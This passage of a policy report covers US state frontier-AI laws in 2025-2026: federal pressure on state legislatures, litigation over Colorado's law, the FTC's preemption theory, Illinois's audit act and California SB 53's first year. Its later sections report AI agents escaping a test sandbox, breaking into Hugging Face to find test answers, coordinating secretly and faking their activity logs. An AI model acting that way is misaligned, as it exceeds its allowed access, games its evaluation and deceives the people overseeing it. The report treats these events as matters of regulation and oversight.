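The amount at risk was also uncertain. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California could lose $1.8 billion in broadband funding. But the state had just committed much of that money to specific network projects, and the order's automatic penalty applied only to non-deployment funds. A day after the signing, Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reported that experts saw legal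 problems with the condition but states were unsure whether they would sue.

### The dispute over the order

The administration defended the order mainly on economic grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the summer's arguments about a patchwork of state laws and the strictest states setting national policy. It said American companies should not face restrictions that their foreign competitors avoid. It also accused California and Colorado of considering laws that would make companies censor their models' output and insert left-wing ideology.

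The objection that one state is setting rules for everyone has some merit when applied to frontier AI laws, but the accusation of ideology does not apply to them. SB 53 does not tell developers what opinions a model should express.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that had opposed SB 53, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, through cheaper purchasing and higher tax revenue from a productivity boom. The estimate depends on how much state laws would otherwise slow the boom, which nobody could measure in 2025, when few of the laws had taken effect.

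Some critics shared the administration's goal of a unified federal standard. One of them, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, said that "only Congress can actually enact one". Bullock distrusted the order's title because "federal framework" had become a popular euphemism for canceling state laws. Most of the order's instructions were about removing state rules rather than writing federal ones.

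Republican-led states were also regulating AI, though attention centered on California and Colorado. The Markup reported that 27 states passed more than 70 AI laws in 2025, and that Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas passed the most after California. All four had Republican-controlled legislatures. Governors and legislators in those states had more reason than Democrats to avoid a fight with Trump. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

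## Federal pressure on individual states in 2026

President Trump's December 2025 executive order gave the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11, 2026 to issue documents aimed at state AI laws. Both missed the deadline. The Justice Department had set up its AI Litigation Task Force by then but had not yet challenged a state law in court. The White House first asked Republican state legislators to drop or scale back their bills, which was quicker than acting through agencies or courts.

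### The missing list and the broadband money

Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state AI laws, which was supposed to guide the Task Force and determine which states would lose their leftover money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. No list had surfaced by late November 2026. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline to start considering a national disclosure standard depends on the list, so the time limit had apparently not started.

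Officials seem to have had trouble defining "onerous." The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs BEAD. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that agency head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee on June 30 that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition.

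The department needs some link of that kind. The order relies on parts of the BEAD law on approving states' plans and uses of the money. According to Lawfare, the implied theory is that officials may consider a state's AI policy when they judge whether its spending is "in the public interest".

NTIA has withheld most of the leftover money from every state, regardless of its AI laws. About $21 billion remained after the agency approved the last of the states' construction plans in August. On September 3 it released part of this for another round, to reach homes and businesses that the earlier rounds had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) estimated that approving those projects could take nine months, and noted that the agency still had to say which states' AI laws made them ineligible for the rest.

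The next day, the agency said it would not issue further guidance right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On September 30, six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, demanded the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay hurts Republican states too. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska wants some of the money for farm technology (Roll Call, 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*).

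In November, California disputed the conditions on its BEAD funding and said it still wanted to enforce two sets of rules that are not AI laws. These were its net neutrality rules and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a telephone company to serve everyone in an area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Advocacy groups had urged the state to turn down the $1.4 billion because they feared the terms would preempt state regulations.

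An unfinished threat can still influence legislators. Without a list, they cannot tell which bills would cost their state money. Their state also has no official decision to challenge in court.

### Memos and phone calls to Republican legislators

On February 12, the White House office that deals with state governments sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The memo called the bill "unfixable" and said the office was "categorically opposed" to it. It did not name a provision the office objected to or give a legal argument.

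HB 286 was the AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, the Republican Utah state representative whose campaign had received $10,000 from Encode. It would have required leading AI companies to adopt child safety plans, protect whistleblowers and explain how they were reducing cybersecurity threats, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill*. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* reported that White House officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no changes would make the bill acceptable.

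Trump had promised in his order that the federal bill it called for would not preempt state child safety laws. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states cited that exemption in a letter asking Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The parents' group ParentsRISE! asked Utah's leaders to move the state's bill forward.

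The appeals failed. House Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, moved to set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). States Newsroom's *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced. The legislature was therefore still willing to regulate AI, but not to pass the bill the White House had singled out.

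In Tennessee, State Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, introduced a bill modeled on the transparency laws in California and New York. On April 7 he told a committee, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House", and said that a phone call that morning had led to the change. The amended version no longer regulated companies for being frontier developers. Yager said it covered "only chatbots".

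Nebraska legislators narrowed a similar bill by State Senator Tanya Storer to cover only chatbots after White House officials contacted lawmakers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One Republican legislator complained to Axios about interference by "unelected bureaucrats". A source familiar with the contacts described them as part of broader conversations about the president's priorities.

Encode and the Secure AI Project had hired lobbyists in both states, and the amendments removed the part of the bills that mattered most to them. The amendments kept the chatbot provisions, which parents and social conservatives supported. Senator Blackburn had made a similar choice in June 2025, when she briefly accepted a moratorium that exempted child safety laws but not frontier AI laws.

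The threat to broadband money seems to have been enough to make Virginia lawmakers hold back on AI legislation during their 2026 session. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the threat influenced them. Democrats controlled the legislature, so loyalty to Trump cannot explain their caution. But the report gives one tracking firm's general judgment, which is much weaker evidence than a sponsor's account of a phone call.

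Louisiana, a Republican-led state, halted several AI bills by late May after the White House threatened its BEAD broadband funds, longform.social reported. MultiState also lists Florida among the states where the administration pressured Republican allies.

### Colorado's law in court

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to disclose and report certain information and to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" on grounds such as race and sex. It did not treat a system as discriminatory if its purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

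Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9 to stop Colorado's AI law. The complaint, xAI (2026), argued that the law would embed the state's "preferred views" in AI systems and that it violated the First Amendment by prohibiting speech Colorado disliked and compelling speech it favored. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported this argument, saying that every stage of AI development involves editorial judgment. The argument fits a chatbot's answer to a political question better than a score that a bank uses to reject a loan application, because the score is closer to a business decision than to an opinion.

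xAI also argued that the law violated the dormant Commerce Clause. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026), the company argued that the law controlled conduct outside Colorado and failed the Pike test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. NetChoice objected that the law could apply to a developer with no presence in Colorado if the developer's system affected a single resident.

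A small developer might not know that a customer was using its software in Colorado. But states often regulate products that outside companies sell to their residents, and pork producers made a similar complaint to the Supreme Court in 2023 and lost. Colorado's law was also easier to confine to one state than a law on frontier models is. A bank knows when it is deciding on a Colorado mortgage and can use different software there, but a company trains one frontier model for all its markets. So even a ruling in Colorado's favor would have left some doubt about SB 53.

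The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump signed the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026). The order had suggested an argument based on interstate commerce, but the department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes. To do that, a company might have to consider race or sex when adjusting its system. The department also argued that the law's diversity exemption permitted discrimination in favor of some groups.

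The objection to the exemption was better supported, because the exemption was in the text of the law. But a court could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the law in force. The broader argument is harder to make because, as LawAI's Charlie Bullock had pointed out when discussing the order, Colorado prohibited only differences in treatment or impact that were already unlawful.

On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend the deadlines in the case, without ruling on the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado would not enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's coming request to block it, and would not penalize violations that occurred up to 14 days after that ruling. According to the National Law Review, xAI had to make its request within 28 days after the state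 either finished its rules for carrying out the law or replaced the law.

On May 14, five weeks after xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* added that the change might make some or all of the claims in xAI's lawsuit moot.

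The National Law Review attributed the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But leading Colorado Democrats had wanted changes long before the Justice Department acted. In its complaint, xAI quoted criticism of the law by Polis and five others, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose job was to defend it. Those five had persuaded the legislature in 2025 to delay the law, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). In March 2026, before xAI sued, a group that Polis had convened published a plan for revising the law. The lawsuits did not start the revision, but they may have made the legislature act faster or cut more of the law.

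### Why the frontier laws escaped, so far

Colorado's law was the only state law that Trump's order had criticized by name. It was easy to attack because the state's governor disliked it and a company was willing to sue. Attacking it also fit the administration's campaign against what Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, called "woke DEI ideology".

The frontier laws offer few of these advantages. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not regulate what a model says or how it treats different groups, so the equal protection argument does not apply to them. The companies with the best grounds to sue also have little desire to do so. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI supported it after Newsom signed it. The RAISE Act does not take full effect until January 2027.

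A plaintiff challenging a frontier law would more likely argue that a state cannot force a company to publish information. xAI has made that argument against a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. A federal district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still weaken transparency laws across the country. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would bind the federal trial courts in California, where a company would probably challenge SB 53. California could partly answer such a challenge by pointing out that SB 53 lets companies withhold trade secrets.

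Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy already want the administration to target the RAISE Act too, S&P Global reported. They argued in a letter that the law's reach made New York a "de facto national regulator".

The Justice Department has also opposed a state AI law that has nothing to do with diversity. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. The department cited Trump's order and argued that the ban was broader than federal law because it could cover an artificial image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against excessive measures that could harm national and economic security.

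A judge denied xAI's request to block the Minnesota law, and it took effect on August 1, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Both chambers of the state legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Some conservatives had expected federal officials not to interfere with laws that protect children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days.

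In both Colorado and Minnesota, the Justice Department joined challenges that xAI had started. The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the Colorado filing was part of the Task Force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Task Force therefore has few publicly known results from its first year. In November the department created a separate AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

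### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, nearly four months late, after a 2–0 vote. The statement is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In the commission's view, users generally expect an AI system's output to be accurate. As Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* explains, a company that deliberately steers the output away from what users expect may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law.

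The commission then concludes that a state law requiring such steering conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC Act has no clause about state AI laws, so the commission has to infer that the Act overrides them. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) called such a law "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. Its example was Colorado's 2024 law, which Polis had replaced seven weeks earlier.

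The theory has a serious weakness. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the policy as aimed at companies that distort their systems' output toward "undisclosed objectives". A company that disclosed its adjustments would presumably deceive nobody and could comply with both federal and state law, which the generic drug makers in the Supreme Court's label cases could not do. The commission could still argue that the state law obstructs a federal purpose, but it would have to show that Congress meant its ban on deception to protect the unadjusted output of software from state regulation.

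Privacy and civil liberties groups urged the commission to withdraw the statement. EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a law meant to protect consumers is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EFF (2026), a joint comment from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar point about the commission's authority and argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by letting the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. It said that requiring disclaimers would make this worse, and warned that the statement was vague enough for officials to use it for "jawboning", or informally pressuring companies to change what their models say.

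The free speech objection resembles xAI's argument against Colorado. If a model's output is protected speech, federal officials also have limited power over it. The FTC can punish a company for lying about its product, but it would have more trouble defending a federal accuracy standard for answers on disputed political questions.

The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even a final version would not bind the courts, but it might influence companies, because a developer could fear a federal investigation for obeying a state law. That risk is small under the frontier laws, which require companies to publish documents and report incidents but not to alter a model's answers.

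### Deterrence without a court victory

By late November 2026, the administration had not won a court ruling striking down a state AI law, but it had helped to stop or shrink frontier bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. Its legal threats may have had little to do with those results. Yager mentioned a phone call from the White House, not a lawsuit or a lost grant, and a Republican legislator has political reasons to accept a White House request even if the order has no legal force. Virginia and Louisiana are better evidence that the threat to broadband money mattered.

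The same pressure did not stop Illinois from enacting SB 315. In June, Illinois and California were the only states still waiting for approval of their BEAD construction plans. Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, told Roth it was hard to believe that two of the "bluest" states were last by chance, and Roth denied holding California to a different standard. Illinois's governor signed the bill in July, and NTIA approved the state's plan the following month. California and New York also kept their frontier laws. The administration has therefore been much better at keeping such laws out of Republican states than at removing existing ones.

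National totals of AI legislation are weak evidence of whether federal pressure deters states. MultiState found that AI legislation was still increasing in 2026, with bills from both parties, but noted that most of the AI laws states have enacted are minor, such as those creating study committees or school guidelines. A state could therefore pass more AI laws than ever and still drop its only bill to regulate developers.

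Researchers could get better evidence by comparing drafts of bills from before and after federal officials contacted their sponsors, and by reading legislators' emails and calendars. They could also check whether states with more BEAD money at stake passed fewer substantive AI laws than states controlled by the same party with less at stake. Comparing bills that the White House opposed with bills it ignored would be less reliable, because officials probably concentrated on the bills most likely to pass. Any comparison of bills would miss those that legislators decided not to introduce, and a threat to a state's budget may have its largest effect on that decision.

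## Illinois's audit law and the effects of the three state laws

The sponsors of California's SB 53 dropped its outside audit requirement to get the bill signed, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without one. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of the act's other provisions copy the California and New York laws.

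### Sixteen days in May

Illinois legislators keep placeholder bills so they can insert new text late in a session. SB 315, filed in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", appears to have been one of them. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill had been idle for a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it unchanged 110 to 0 on May 27.

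Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, carried SB 315 in the House. The Republican minority leaders in both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, cosponsored it. Earlier in the year, Republicans in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska had shelved or narrowed frontier AI bills after the White House contacted them. Illinois Republicans had less reason to do the same, because Democrats could have passed the bill without them.

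OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. CNHI, a newspaper publisher, reported that legislators followed the California and New York models at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a "de facto" national standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A third state law on the same model makes the eventual federal text easier for OpenAI to predict.

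Anthropic had argued in California that a common legal duty would keep competitors from cutting back their voluntary safety programs. An audit does this better than disclosure alone because it can show that a competitor isn't following its published plan. Both companies can also afford an audit more easily than a smaller developer that grows past the revenue threshold.

The trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary identified the audits as the part of the bill that some industry groups still objected to. Few of the companies these groups represent would need an audit, so the groups may have worried more about the precedent than the cost.

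### An auditor the company chooses and pays

The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company hires and pays the auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety.

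The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The company may require the auditor to read that material on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The report must also list everyone who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature.

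Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report itself, the company may still make the redactions the act allows for trade secrets, security and public safety. The state could therefore know less than the auditor about why a company failed.

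Guaranteed access would still improve on the reviews companies now permit voluntarily. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside groups investigate. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other was Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An Illinois auditor who accepted such terms on matters the act covers could not do the job the act describes.

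The act limits the audit to its section on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. Some summaries suggest a broader scope. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations generally. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor could still check compliance with part of the incident rules indirectly, because a framework must describe how the company responds to incidents and the company must follow its framework.

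The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed professional rules that accountants have developed over decades, but auditors of frontier AI safety have no comparable rules. Representative Lofgren raised a similar objection to SB 1047. Illinois's auditors have an easier task than auditors under that bill would have had, though, because they mainly have to check whether a company did what it promised.

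Checking a company against its own framework makes the audit feasible but limits what it can achieve. If a company promises in its framework to run a certain test before each release, the auditor can check that it did, but the act gives the auditor no standard for objecting that the test was too easy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, which is accurate if "compliance" means following rules the company mostly wrote.

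Auditors may also compete to be lenient. Only a few companies will need these audits, so an auditor that loses one client could lose much of its business. A developer that dislikes a strict report can hire someone else the next year, and the ban on paying for a particular result does not prevent this. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Illinois has no equivalent for AI auditors, and the act's fines for a missing audit fall on the developer. The published methods and signatures give an auditor a reputation to protect, though outsiders will have trouble judging a heavily redacted report.

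The two auditing laws Newsom signed in September regulate auditors in California but don't require developers to hire one. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 1, 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit but specifies little about who is qualified to perform it, so developers could satisfy it with auditors approved in California. They may have a reason to, because SB 813 lets a court consider a completed audit if someone sues the developer over harm from its AI. SB 315 offers no such advantage, since it leaves all existing liability in place. It also creates no new right for private people to sue.

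### One template, three enforcers

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They use nearly the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and require frameworks that cover the same ten topics. They also require a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. The table shows where the laws differ.

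| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for other incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
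| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What an approved federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Potentially the whole act, if the federal standard requires audits |
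| City and county rules | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers offer the same models nationwide. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard, mainly because of its 72-hour deadline.

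The case for a common standard is stronger. Levi and colleagues say New York's law has a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but both figures come from the version the state replaced in March. Most of the remaining differences concern deadlines, forms and where to send them. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and one framework can serve all three states. Illinois's audit is the only costly addition. A company has to publish the results on its website, so officials in California and New York can read them too.

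The standard is national only in what it makes public. Anyone in the country can read a developer's framework, but officials in the other 47 states have no right to the confidential summaries of internal risks and cannot sue under these laws. The three laws could also diverge. New York's office can write further reporting rules, and legislators there have already introduced a stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0.

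Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not become law by late October 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Michigan's House Bill 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill as signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranked the Michigan bill, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the three most significant of their kind. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, which makes the consensus look narrower than the near-unanimous votes in Illinois would suggest.

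### SB 53's first year

Only California's SB 53 was in force in 2026, so the evidence on how these laws work covers one state and less than a year. California's first annual report on incidents, due in 2027, will not name the developers involved.

The leading developers publish safety frameworks and model cards, but most did so before the law required it. Better evidence of the law's effect would be a company changing a decision because it had to follow its framework. OpenAI may have done this in August 2026, when it said that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack ability and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). A working framework should produce such a pause, but this one also came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which gave OpenAI ample reason to be careful without any law.

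Other evidence suggests the opposite. The Future of Life Institute regularly grades leading AI companies on safety. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, according to the institute's latest index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for much stricter rules. But SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes the new framework and gives a reason. The law may even encourage them, since a company cannot break a promise it has withdrawn. Competition would also explain the changes, and nobody has yet separated the two causes.

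The only detailed public accusation that a company broke its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards once a model posed a "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards.

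OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability.

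The dispute depends on whether OpenAI explained its framework or changed it. An explanation needs no special procedure, but a material change requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A remark in a model's safety report is a poor substitute for that. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. An auditor of the kind Illinois requires would have had to state in writing whether OpenAI had deviated from its framework.

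Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her complaint was mainly about missing information. California has no auditors checking compliance, and the internal-risk summaries go to an emergency agency that must keep them confidential. No fine or lawsuit under the law is publicly known.

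Two policy reports published in the autumn of 2026 defended the law's general approach. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually skeptical of regulation, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues described SB 53 as a critical first step and said its success depended on decisions California was still making, such as how much detail to expect in a framework and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also thought the state had to ensure that it learned enough about serious incidents.

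Several people who worked on the Carnegie report now have a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's expert group, has since joined Anthropic. Another of its writers now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports, and an adviser on the report has moved to OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the analysis, but they suggest that few people outside the companies and the state have the expertise to check them.

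### The break-in that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from launching cyberattacks and cut the test environment off from the internet, except for one service that fetched software. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents had found a hidden message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

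At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. AEI concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in any of the three state laws. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services added that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, because reports of every stolen password would make serious incidents harder for the agency to find.

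However, the law's rule on deceptive models might have covered the attack, because it can require a report even if nobody is hurt. METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED understood that exclusion to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception of its own staff. The company could argue that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, a judgment the law initially leaves to the developer.

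Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. He could look beyond the reporting rule and ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which must cover the risks of models it uses internally, including models that get around its oversight. The public has since learned of other cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require companies to report any of these incidents.

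Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks it would have started work on mandatory audits earlier. Both fought for the bill and have an interest in saying so. SB 1047 would at least have required a plan for preventing such failures and an outside audit during 2026. However, an audit might easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers had not found. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still wants Congress to regulate the subject.

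Wiener, Didech and Alex Bores, who each sponsored one of the three state laws, responded to the attack in early September by asking the companies to agree on a safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. They had to ask because none of their laws lets a state order a company to stop testing or using a dangerous model.

California officials have since proposed to change that. On November 18, the state published recommendations that Newsom had requested in a September executive order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists minimum standards set by the state instead of the companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency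 and limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are only recommendations, but they imply that state officials consider SB 53 too weak less than a year after it took effect.

### Below the 10^26 line

A company owes most of these duties only for models above the computing threshold, and some of the most capable models may fall below it. A common estimate of the computing power used to train a language model is:

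training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate includes only these active parameters.

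For a large model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

That is less than half the legal threshold. To cross it, the developer would have to train a model of the same size on more than 83 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 417 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens.

The three statutes also count the computing power that a developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. In this example, that later work would have to use more computing power than the original training run to bring the total above 10^26. The statutes do not mention the computing power used to train a larger model whose output helps train a smaller one. New York's original bill had a separate rule for models made that way, but the 2026 amendment removed it.

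This problem has already arisen. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing power it takes to train Claude models, and attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms.

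If Kaplan counted operations as the statutes do, most of the year's Claude models were not legally frontier models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it would not owe transparency reports for the others. Its legally required framework would not have to cover them, and it would not have to report a loss of control over one of them, even if somebody died. Illinois encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. Anthropic has said that it already published this kind of information voluntarily, so the public may not notice a difference until a company stops publishing it.

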